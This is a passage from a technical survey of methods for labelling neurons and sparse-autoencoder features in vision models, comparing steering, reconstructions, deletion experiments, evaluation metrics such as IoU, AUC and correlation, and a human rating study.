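A label can also describe a feature's effect. Ferrando and colleagues did this with the vision part of a VLM, because the language part can put the effect into words. Their method, steering, works as follows:

1. Give the VLM a plain white image.
2. In one layer of the vision encoder, add the feature's direction to the activations at every position, multiplied by a strength that they chose using 500 other features.
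3. Ask the VLM to describe the "highlighted element" in a single sentence, and use its answer as the label.

If the feature represents snow, the VLM should describe snow even though the image is blank. The method needs no probing dataset, so dogs in the top images can't mislead it. It also needs only one image per feature.

The table compares labels from steering, from the top five images, and from a combination of the two, in which the VLM gets the top images while the feature is switched on. IoU measures overlap with the active region, and AUC again compares images generated from the label with random photographs.

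| Model and score | Steering | Top images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, IoU (masks) | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 3, AUC (masks) | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3, AUC (heatmaps) | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| InternVL3, IoU (masks) | 0.220 | 0.224 | 0.228 |
| InternVL3, AUC (masks) | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.823 |
| InternVL3, AUC (heatmaps) | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering alone does about as well as the top images on overlap but clearly worse on AUC. The combination does best in every row. Ferrando and colleagues say it is best on all their measures, which is nearly true. In a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, steering alone had the highest overlap (0.204, against 0.196 for the combination with masks), though the combination still had the highest AUC.

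The AUC comparison is a little unfair to steering. A steering label describes the effect that switching on a feature has on the rest of the VLM, whereas AUC tests whether a label describes what activates the feature. The effect and the cause will often match, but they can differ.

The VLM always has to describe something, so its answer might come from the prompt rather than the feature. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on 1,000 features by adding random directions of the same size. The AUC fell from 0.691 to 0.439, so the real labels contain information about the features. The CLIP score fell only from 0.186 to 0.179, which suggests that it is a poor measure of whether a label is right.

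The VLM can still hallucinate. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the largest version of Gemma 3 a blank image with no feature switched on, it described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". Two smaller versions correctly described a blank white image, although the largest version generally wrote the best steering labels. If a weak feature gets the label "bird", it would be worth checking the model's description of the blank image without that feature.

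Steering was also meant to help with labels that name an animal when the feature responds to the background. Among the 300 features that Ferrando and colleagues examined for this error in Gemma 3, adding steering to masks reduced the number of such labels from 23 to 12, but adding it to heatmaps reduced the number only from 125 to 116. Switching a feature on evidently doesn't stop the VLM from describing a visible animal. Steering alone produced no such labels, but only because the count includes only features that steering had labelled as backgrounds.

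A less demanding way to use steering is to compare the label it produces with the one from the top images. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more similar the two labels were, the better the label from the top images tended to score. Disagreement between the two could therefore identify labels that need checking.

Some features may have too little effect for steering to reveal what they represent, even if their top images are clear. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tested 12,000 SAE features from one layer of CLIP, and only 1,322 passed its threshold for steerability. That share depends on the threshold and on how the paper measures an effect, so it doesn't carry over directly to VLMs.

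### Turning the change back into a picture

Steering has the same weakness as captions, in that the VLM may not mention the visual property that matters. Gu and colleagues instead turn the changed activations back into an image, using a decoder trained to rebuild pictures from a vision model's activations. They start with a real photograph and keep only the patches that contain most of the feature's activation. At each of these patches, they change the activations h to

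h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

Here z is the feature's activation at the patch, w is its direction, and γ is the factor that scales the activation. If z is 3, then γ = 0 subtracts 3w and removes the feature, γ = 1 changes nothing, and γ = 2 adds 3w and doubles the feature. The decoder then turns each result into an image, so a person or a VLM can compare the image with less of the feature to the image with more.

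For one feature, the top images showed birds with pale tail feathers. The feature could have represented the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or the bird's flight. As Gu and colleagues increased the feature, the tail became whiter, which suggests that the feature represents the tail's colour.

They measured the benefit with their test in which GPT-5.6-Terra picks which of two similar photographs activates a feature more. This time, the model got the images themselves instead of a written label. These are the results for features of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, where guessing would give 50%:

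| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Reconstructions help with birds and cars, where features often represent small details, but not with ImageNet. Low-activation images help more than reconstructions on all four datasets and are much easier to obtain. Results are similar for a second model, SigLIP 2, except that reconstructions also help slightly on ImageNet.

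Reconstructions didn't help when GPT-5.6-Terra had to put the evidence into words. On 200 features from NABirds, labels written from the top and low-activation images gave an accuracy of 67.3%, and adding reconstructions gave 67.1%. With the images themselves in place of a written label, adding reconstructions raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. Gu and colleagues suggest that one short sentence can't hold all the information. So reconstructions seem more useful for a person studying a particular feature than for producing thousands of labels.

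The reconstructions also may not show the feature accurately. If a picture shows more of a feature, running it through the vision model again should activate the feature more. Gu and colleagues found that the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. In the other cases, the visible change was probably not what the feature responds to, or the decoder drew it badly.

The method was more reliable for features of the class token. The decoder can't use the class token, so Gu and colleagues find the patch features that most affect the target feature and change them together. The target then moved in the right direction 87.0% of the time. In the three examples they break down, the patch feature with the most influence was an "Elsewhere" feature.

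Another experiment changed the patches directly along the gradient, the direction that raises the target fastest. At one strength, this raised the target by 342.5 inside the network, but the decoded picture lowered it by 18.5. A large internal effect therefore doesn't guarantee that the picture shows what the feature represents.

### Finding and removing units by their labels

Labels can also help people find units that a model perhaps shouldn't have. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the MILAN team audited 12 image classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with every face blurred. They searched MILAN's labels for the words "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected the matching units by hand. They found 142 units that respond to human faces, compared with 213 in models trained on unblurred images.

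Blurring the faces therefore reduced the number of face units by a third. Several of the remaining units seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. The inspection removes units that MILAN wrongly labelled as responding to faces, but it misses face units that MILAN gave labels such as "people" or "similar patterns". MILAN's labels can be vague, so both counts are probably too low. The counts also don't show whether the classifiers use these units.

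To find out whether a model uses a unit, researchers can delete it by setting its activation to zero. The MILAN team did this with a classifier that relied too much on written words. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with a random, usually wrong, class name in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text.

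MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The team ranked these units by how important they were to the model's performance on ordinary validation images, and deleted the least important first. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the lost accuracy. However, the team used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting units. When they didn't use those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

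As a control, the team ranked all the units in the same way, regardless of label, and deleted units from that ranking. Accuracy improved by less than one point. MILAN's labels therefore helped to find the units that made the model vulnerable to misleading text. The labels needn't all be correct to be useful here, as long as units with text labels respond to text more often than other units do.

The team also found that deleting units whose labels had many adjectives or prepositions from an ImageNet classifier reduced accuracy faster than deleting random units. They conclude that units for attributes and relations are relatively important. But units with adjectives in their labels are most common in early layers, which all later layers depend on, so their position could explain at least part of the effect.

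### What deletion proves

When Bai and colleagues removed the "fishing" units from the fourth layer of their satellite image classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on the EuroSAT dataset, its accuracy didn't change. Removing the units labelled "pink" or "purple" had a very different effect:

| Units removed | Share of the layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 95.26% |
| "fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% |
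| "pink" or "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% |

Removing the "pink" and "purple" units reduced accuracy to zero for six classes, including forest, pasture and residential areas. Accuracy fell only from 95% to 88% for annual crops, and from 93% to 76% for rivers. Bai and colleagues conclude that pink and purple are spuriously correlated with the six classes.

The experiment shows that the model depends on the second group and not the first, but it doesn't show that the second group responds to pink or purple. The labels were used only to choose which units to remove together. If all the "pink" and "purple" labels had been "bicycle", Bai and colleagues would have removed the same units and got the same 24.33%. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* makes the same criticism of deletion experiments in general. They identify the units a model relies on, but they don't test whether the descriptions of those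 units are right.

The odd labels in both groups may come from the everyday photographs in the probing dataset, although Bai and colleagues don't suggest this. The "pink" and "purple" units clearly matter for satellite images, but they may respond to something else in those images. Labelling both groups again with only satellite images would be a simple way to check.

It is also unclear how much of the drop to 24.33% is due to these particular units, because Bai and colleagues do not report removing the same number of random units from this model. They ran that control on a different land-cover model, where removing random units lowered performance by about 0.6 to 2.7 points, even when they removed more than half of a layer. But they retrained that model's classifier after each removal, which would have repaired much of the damage.

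Setting neurons' activations to zero can reduce a model's performance for reasons unrelated to what the neurons do, because zeros can be unlike the model's normal activations. To avoid this, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each neuron's activation with the one it has on a different input. The problem is probably smaller in a ResNet, where a single unit is often at zero anyway, but setting nearly 30% of a layer to zero at once is still far from normal.

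Deleting units is better evidence about a label when we can predict from the label which results should change. In the MILAN team's experiment, the labels implied that removing text units should help on images with misleading text, and it did. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) applies a similar test to neurons in VLMs, although it selects them by their influence on a task rather than by a label. Removing the neurons specific to reading text in images harmed that task much more than captioning, retrieval or answering questions. The paper also removes equal numbers of random neurons as a control. A similar test for the EuroSAT model would be to remove the "pink" and "purple" units and check whether performance drops more on satellite images that contain those colours than on ones that don't.

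## Measuring whether a label is too general or too specific

The scores used so far often rank different labelling methods first, partly because some hardly change when a label is too general and others hardly change when it is too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for both weaknesses.

### Pets among six animals

A probing dataset consists of six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the two dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet". Four measures compare the images that a label fits with the images that activate the unit:

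- *Recall* is the share of the activating images that the label fits.
- *Precision* is the share of the images fitting the label that activate the unit.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU) works as in Network Dissection, but here it counts images instead of pixels.
- *Correlation* uses the size of the activation, not just whether the unit is active:

correlation = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

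Here a is the unit's activation on an image, and c is 1 if the label fits the image and 0 if it doesn't.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

The first three columns come from Oikarinen and colleagues' paper, and the correlations are calculated from the same six images. "Animal" has perfect recall because it fits all three activating images, but it also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Dog" has perfect precision because both dogs activate the unit, but the label doesn't fit the cat, which also activates it. Only "pet" has both perfect recall and perfect precision. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the label fits every image, so c never varies and can't predict anything.

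Some papers swap the names of recall and precision because they treat the unit as a detector and measure how well it finds the concept. Zhou and colleagues (2014) do this, as do Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*.

### What ratings of top images measure

In the most common human test, raters see a unit's top images and judge whether the label fits them. This measures recall, the share of activating images that the label fits. Raters never see images that leave the unit inactive, so they can't notice when a label also fits thousands of them.

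"Animal", "dog" and "outdoor photograph" all fit the ten photographs of dogs on snow, so each gets a recall of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues think researchers settled on measuring recall partly because it takes little work, whereas measuring precision requires knowing whether the label fits images from the whole dataset.

Dalal and colleagues measured how often neurons are active on images that don't match their labels. They labelled the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier, then searched Google for each label to collect images of the concept. The neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two directions of a road, was active on 95.5% of the images found with that phrase, but also on 85.0% of the images found with other labels. When they counted the neuron as active only above 40% of its maximum, the figure for other labels fell to 19.7%.

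In Oikarinen and colleagues' terms, 95.5% is the label's precision. Its recall depends on how common central reservations are. If they appear in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images that activate the neuron at all will show one, so the label covers almost none of the images that activate the neuron.

Dalal and colleagues confuse the share of non-buffet images that activate a neuron with the share of activations that are wrong. Their "buffet" neuron passes 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they conclude that reading such an activation as "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That would be true only if buffets were very common. If 100 of 10,000 images showed a buffet, about 1,225 of the others would also pass the 20% threshold. The reading would then be wrong more than 90% of the time, even if every buffet image passed it.

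### Removing half the labels and doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two tests that don't depend on what the labels mean. Both start with a unit's correct label and a list of the images that label fits.

The *Missing Labels Test* removes a random half of the images from the list, which imitates a label that is too specific. The *Extra Labels Test* adds random images until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too general. A useful measure should give either altered list a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted only drops larger than 0.001.

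They ran the tests in eight settings, which included hidden and output units of image classifiers and output units of two language models. They also ran them on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A measure passes if its score drops for more than 90% of units in every test. These are the averages over the eight settings for some of the 18 measures:

| Measure | Score drops when half the labels are missing | Score drops when there are twice as many |
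|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, ranking images by how well the label fits | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, ranking images by activation | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only the last five measures pass. F1 combines precision and recall, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for counting a label as present varies. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means.

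The two kinds of AUC are easy to mix up. INVERT and CoSy use the kind that ranks images by activation, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC". This kind is biased towards labels that are too specific, while the other is biased towards labels that are too general.

Both kinds fail because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 50 of 50,000 images, which is how often a single class appears in ImageNet's validation set, and 0 on all the others. The correct label scores 1 on every measure. The table shows the scores for a label that fits only 25 of the 50 images, and for a label that fits all 50 and 50 others:

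| Measure | Fits 25 of the 50 | Fits the 50 and 50 others |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC, ranking by how well the label fits | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| AUC, ranking by activation | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

AUC by activation compares the images that fit the label with the 49,975 that don't. The 25 images the label misses make up only 0.05% of those 49,975, so they barely affect the score. They barely affect MAD either, because they raise the average activation of the 49,975 only from 0 to 0.0005. IoU and correlation avoid this problem because neither gains much from the tens of thousands of images where the label is absent and the unit is inactive.

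If the unit were active on 10% of images, losing half the labels would clearly reduce AUC by activation, to about 0.97. So AUC and MAD can work for common concepts, but many units respond to rare ones, and training pushes SAE features to be active rarely.

A random half of a concept differs from a narrower concept, so the tests could be unrealistic. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated them on ImageNet with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet. The percentages changed for some measures, but the same five passed.

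Even a metric that passes can be unreliable. IoU passes on average, but when half the labels were missing, its score dropped for only 57% of output units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. It did much better on hidden units, probably in part because Oikarinen and colleagues had used IoU to choose the "correct" labels for them. Adding 1 to all of a unit's activations made cosine similarity nearly useless for picking the right label, even though this makes no practical difference to the network, since the next layer can cancel it out. Correlation is therefore the safest choice of the five.

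The weighted PMI score that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use to choose labels gave mixed results and failed the Extra Labels Test when λ was small. This is consistent with the vague labels MILAN produces with a λ of 0.2.

### When the wrong answers are too easy

Oikarinen and colleagues also checked the measures on units whose correct labels are known. They scored every unit-label pair, then calculated how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the wrong ones. A perfect measure gets 1, and random guessing gets about 0.

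They first did this for the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as labels. They then added 400 broader categories, both as labels and as extra units that they built for the purpose:

| Measure | Class names only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| MAD | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| AUC, ranking by activation | 0.942 | 0.812 |
| IoU or F1 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
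| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 |

Recall looks almost perfect when the candidate labels are all class names. No two classes share an image, so a wrong label fits none of the images that should activate the unit. When the candidates also include broader categories that fit the same images, those categories get the same recall as the right label, and recall's score as a measure drops sharply.

This undermines the common practice of validating a measure by showing that correct labels score higher than random ones, as CoSy does. Such a check shows that a measure scores "teapot" below "dog" for a dog unit, but labelling methods rarely make that mistake. They are more likely to choose a label that is too general, such as "animal", or too specific, such as "dog on snow".

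Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 over ten settings, compared with 0.70 for MAD and 0.67 for recall. Nearly all the units in these settings were output units or others trained to detect a named concept, so results could differ for hidden units.

### What this means for generated-image scores

Scores based on generated images use AUC by activation, MAD or a similar measure, and Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the test's design requires this. The test treats images generated from the label as showing the concept and the control photographs as not showing it. Some control photographs do show it but aren't labeled as such, and a measure sensitive to these missing labels would lower the score of a correct label. The test therefore has to use a measure that ignores missing labels, and such a measure can't detect a label that is too specific.

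Dividing by the standard deviation of a unit's activations on the control photographs, as CoSy does for MAD, doesn't help because the divisor is the same for every label.

Zaigrajew and colleagues give an example of this effect. For one unit, their method LINE chose the label "hen", which has an AUC of 0.96. Generated pictures for the second-place label, "feather boa", activated the unit almost as strongly (1.36, compared with 1.48 for hens). A unit that responds to feather boas can't be specific to hens, but the AUC for "hen" doesn't show this. LINE also tried the broader label "feathers", but its pictures activated the unit at only 0.26. Perhaps "feathers" is wrong too, or perhaps the generator drew loose feathers while the unit responds to a mass of them.

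A high score on generated images is still good evidence that a label isn't spurious or much too general, since pictures of the concept do activate the unit. But it can't show that one method describes units better than another if the higher-scoring method may only have named a narrower part of what activates them. This limitation applies to LINE's lead on AUC and to Contrastive Semantic Projection's lead over Linear Explanations, which appears on generated images but not on correlation. MAIA's evaluation is less affected because it pools prompts from several methods.

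Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images to measure precision and people or a model to measure recall on real photographs, then combining the two into an F1 score. Another option is to have a model judge whether each image contains the concept, including the control photographs, so that no labels are missing. They also tried combining the two kinds of AUC, which passed both tests on simulated units but fell just short of the 90% threshold on real hidden units in ResNet-50.

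### How the test images are chosen

Even correlation fails if it is calculated on the wrong images. To save money, some researchers score a label on a mix of top images and random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each, correlation dropped for only 60% of units in the Extra Labels Test, compared with 99.9% when they used all the images.

The reason is again that most concepts are rare. If a label wrongly fits 50 extra images out of 50,000, a random sample of 25 images has about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. Otherwise, the overly general label gets the same score as the correct one.

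Chiaburu and colleagues use this kind of sample to score SAE features, with a method adapted from language models:

1. A captioning model describes each patch of an image separately.
2. A language model reads the patch captions for five of a feature's top ten images, along with the activation at each patch on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a label.
3. A language model gets the label and the patch captions for the other five top images and five random ones, and predicts the activation at every patch.
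4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

This patch-level score is stricter than a score for whole images, because a label that matches the wrong part of a top image scores lower. But five random images will rarely contain anything that a moderately broad label wrongly matches.

The dataset affects how often random images reveal that a label is too general. CUB, one of the three datasets Chiaburu and colleagues use, contains only birds. If a feature responds to red heads and gets the label "bird", all five random images will show birds and count against the label. Oikarinen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On CUB, where they used only concepts that appear in at least 5% of images, the mixed sample detected extra labels for about 94% of units, compared with around half on ImageNet and Places365.

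Another solution is to choose difficult images, as Gu and colleagues did with their pairs of similar photographs. The label "bird" doesn't help if both photographs show birds. With 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and vision model, the averages should be fairly precise. The averages don't cover every feature, though, because Gu and colleagues first removed features that were almost never active, active nearly everywhere, or more active on backgrounds.

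### One word that beat every method

Researchers can avoid choosing test images by comparing labels with descriptions that people wrote for the same units. Bai and colleagues tried this with MILANNOTATIONS, the human descriptions used to train MILAN. They used 103 units from ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar. They also tested giving every unit the label "depictions".

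| Similarity measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" | One person's description with another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| mpnet | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

"Depictions" has the highest average of any label on all three measures, although Describe-and-Dissect scores slightly higher on CLIP and BERTScore in the fourth layer. The real methods also rank differently depending on the measure, with Describe-and-Dissect best on two and worst on the third.

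Bai and colleagues argue that disagreement between the annotators favors vague labels. If three people describe a unit as "dogs", "white areas" and "things outdoors", a specific label can match only one description, while a vague label is moderately close to all three. They conclude that the dataset shouldn't be used as a set of correct answers.

The last column supports this explanation, since people's descriptions were hardly more similar to one another than to the automatic labels. Measured with mpnet, "depictions" was about twice as close to the human descriptions as those descriptions were to each other. The language models used to compare the texts may also contribute, if they place a word about pictures near any description of a picture.

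MILAN's evaluation has the same weakness, because it measured agreement with the annotators' descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues object to this kind of comparison in general, because it works only if every unit has one correct description. Even perfect agreement would not show whether the label predicts activation, since the annotators saw only each unit's top 15 images.

Bai and colleagues tried a more practical test of whether labels are too vague. They took class names from three other datasets, found the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest to each name, and measured how well that unit's activation identified the class. The average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74 with labels from Describe-and-Dissect, and between 0.59 and 0.65 with labels from MILAN. They suggest that MILAN's labels are so generic that it's hard to find the right unit for a class. The test is better evidence than similarity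 to human descriptions, because the labels have to work on new images. But it covers only the units whose labels were closest to a class name, and this kind of AUC doesn't detect labels that are too specific.

### Raters who saw more than the top images

When they published their tests, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that used a measure that passes both. The same research group ran one later in 2025. For each label, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw 15 images at a time and selected those that contained the labelled concept. The researchers used the answers to estimate the correlation between the label and the unit's activation over ImageNet's whole validation set.

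Having several people rate all 50,000 images for every label would have been far too expensive, so the researchers used two techniques to reduce the number of ratings.

Most random images neither fit the label nor activate the unit, so rating them adds little information. The researchers therefore used importance sampling. They showed workers more of the images that matter for the correlation, which they found using SigLIP's estimates of where the concept appears, and then corrected for the uneven selection. If an image was 20 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling, its rating counted one twentieth as much. A plain mixture of top and random images lacks this correction, so it favours labels that are too general.

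**Noise correction.** When a concept is rare, even a small worker error rate can produce more false positives than true ones. The researchers therefore used each rating to update SigLIP's estimate of the probability that the image shows the concept. As an invented example, suppose SigLIP gives a 2% chance that an image shows a ground beetle, and workers are wrong 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one "yes" raises the chance to about 16%, and a second raises it to about 62%. A simple vote would have recorded a beetle in both cases. The researchers also calculated a version that starts from the same probability for every image, so that SigLIP doesn't influence how the ratings are interpreted.

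With these techniques, two workers per image and 90 images per label were enough, which cost 72 cents per label. The study tested five labels for each of 200 random neurons, half from a late layer of ResNet-50 and half from a late layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, for a total of $720. The researchers estimate that it would have cost $108,000 without the techniques, or 150 times as much, although elsewhere they say the techniques cut the cost only about 40-fold.

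They selected the five methods with an automated version of the test, in which SigLIP took the workers' place. Network Dissection and MILAN did too badly to be included. Linear Explanations had to use a single concept, not its usual weighted sum. These are the average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, same starting probability | ResNet-50, SigLIP's estimates | ViT, same starting probability | ViT, SigLIP's estimates | Average |
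|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column, but its lead is less certain than it appears from the averages. It uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP's estimates also affect two of the columns. In the other two, it leads the next method by only 0.02 to 0.03, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

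All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.195 accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation. Workers' mistakes lower the correlations somewhat, and a yes-or-no label can't predict how strongly a neuron responds, but most of these labels are clearly poor descriptions of what the neurons do.

### Why the favourites fell back

Describe-and-Dissect easily beat CLIP-Dissect when workers rated labels against ten top images. Here the two score about the same on ResNet-50, and CLIP-Dissect scores much higher on the vision transformer. MAIA also does no better than INVERT, although it can design its own experiments. The researchers found it somewhat surprising that methods built on large language models didn't beat simpler ones.

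Their main explanation is that these methods focus on the images that activate a neuron most, so the labels are too specific to describe weaker activations. A label like "dogs playing in the snow" may describe ten photographs very well, but if the neuron responds moderately to all snow, most of the images that activate it won't fit the label.

The language-model methods were also less consistent. Some of their labels were very accurate and detailed, but others were poor enough to bring down the average.

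CLIP-Dissect uses only the top 100 images and still came second, so the focus on top images can't be the whole explanation. Its single-word labels may be broader than generated phrases. INVERT uses every image but did no better than MAIA. This is less surprising because INVERT chooses labels by the kind of AUC that fails the Missing Labels Test. The form of the label and the measure used to select it therefore seem to matter as well as the range of images.

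The extra computing time didn't produce better labels either. Labelling all the neurons in the ResNet-50 layer takes about five minutes with CLIP-Dissect and an hour with Linear Explanations, but about 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours with MAIA.

The study may be slightly biased against detailed labels. The workers weren't experts, and the researchers acknowledge that this could favour simple concepts over ones that need specialist knowledge. The researchers also replaced the language model in Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B, although Bai and colleagues' own tests suggest this shouldn't have made it worse.

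On the vision transformer, the automated version of the test ranked the five methods in the same order as the workers did, even when SigLIP's estimates were not used to interpret the ratings. On ResNet-50, the order was nearly the same. This agreement is encouraging for the many studies that use a CLIP-type model to estimate correlations, at least for comparing methods on ordinary photographs.

### Would SAE features change the ranking?

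All 200 neurons came from late layers of ImageNet classifiers. The researchers think Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA might do better on SAE features, because these are more likely to respond to a single concept and the top images alone may be enough to describe them. For example, a feature that is active on almost nothing but Big Ben would have few moderate activations for a summary of the top images to miss.

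This is plausible, but their study didn't test it, and it depends on SAE features being simpler than neurons, which researchers still dispute. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) explains that the MonoSemanticity score, a common measure of how simple a feature is, is the average similarity between the images that strongly activate the feature. A feature can therefore score well because its top images look alike, even if the images that activate it weakly are unrelated to them.

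## Units whose images share no single nameable concept

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, one neuron responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's label for it leaves out the cupcakes. The paper counts this as one of the method's failures. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk et al., 2023) reports similar neurons in Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. One is most active on toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog, and another on peacocks and vans.

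A method that must give such a unit one short label can name part of the set, or choose a phrase broad enough to cover all of it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 60 images of dog faces and 40 of cupcakes, and 0 on the other 49,900 images in the probing dataset. Suppose also that "animals and food" fits 10,000 images, including those 100:

| Label | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
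| dog faces | 0.6 | 1 | 0.77 |
| cupcakes | 0.4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| animals and food | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| dog faces or cupcakes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People who rate labels against the top images would prefer "animals and food" to "dog faces", because it fits every image. But "dog faces" would score higher on a generated-image test, because pictures of dog faces activate the unit strongly. Neither test would show that the unit responds to two separate things.

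### Grouping the exemplars

One remedy is to sort the exemplars into groups and label each group. O'Mahony and colleagues did this as follows.

1. Take the 100 images that activate a neuron most, and record the activations of all 2,048 channels in its layer for each image.
2. Merge the images into clusters, starting with the most similar, until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold.
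3. Re-sort the images into that number of clusters with a second algorithm, k-means. Remove images that fit their cluster poorly, and any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activations in each remaining cluster. The average gives a direction in the layer, which replaces the neuron as the thing to be named.

For one neuron, this produced a cluster of apples, a cluster of sports scenes and three images of net-like patterns. The third step removed the net-like images because there were too few of them. It also removed many outliers, leaving 52 of the 100 images. The labels "apples" and "sports" would therefore leave almost half of the neuron's top images unexplained.

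The number of labels depends on the threshold. For example, another neuron responds to underwater scenes, including scuba divers. A low threshold separates the divers from the coral, while a higher one keeps them together. Both results are reasonable, so the threshold sets how detailed the description is, and we can't use it to determine how many concepts the neuron really has. O'Mahony and colleagues report that most of the neurons they analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree, but that finding also depends on the threshold.

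They also asked eight people, three of them experts, to check concepts from the first eight neurons. The participants always spotted the image that didn't belong, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. But the odd image came from a different concept, and concepts as different as apples and football pitches are easy to tell apart. The participants also saw the images that best matched each new direction, not the ones that most activated the original neuron. The directions evidently have recognisable themes, but the study didn't test whether a pair of labels predicts what the neuron does.

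A unit may respond for the same reason to images that a person would consider unrelated. For example, a toilet roll and a dog's face could both be pale, rounded shapes with something dark in the middle. *DUNE* (2026) clusters images by which units in the preceding layer contributed to the activation, ignoring the overall strength of their contributions. If the same earlier units contributed in both cases, the toilet rolls and the dogs should fall into one cluster. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters automatically.

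For neurons in language models, *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks descriptions into small parts, then clusters the parts because many repeat one another. Clustering image captions would work similarly but would miss whatever the captions leave out.

Each extra cluster adds a label and leaves fewer images to support each one. If ten exemplars form two clusters of five, the five images in one cluster could easily share something by chance, such as a fence. Cluster labels therefore need testing on new images even more than ordinary labels do.

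### "A or B" labels and ranges of activation

A compound label such as "dog faces or cupcakes" describes the unit without splitting it. The MILAN paper tested Compositional Explanations, which builds logical formulas of this kind, and found that its agreement with human descriptions was 0.01 to 0.03, far below that of Network Dissection's single concepts. This is weak evidence against compound labels, because the paper attributes part of the gap to Network Dissection's larger vocabulary, and a logical formula will rarely resemble a sentence that a person wrote.

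Overfitting is a more serious problem. The 1,473 concepts on INVERT's list form about 1.1 million pairs, so about 5,400 unrelated pairs would pass its significance test by chance, compared with about seven single concepts. Adding alternatives always lets a label cover more exemplars, until it just lists what each one shows. An extra alternative is worth adding only if it improves the prediction on images that weren't used to choose the label.

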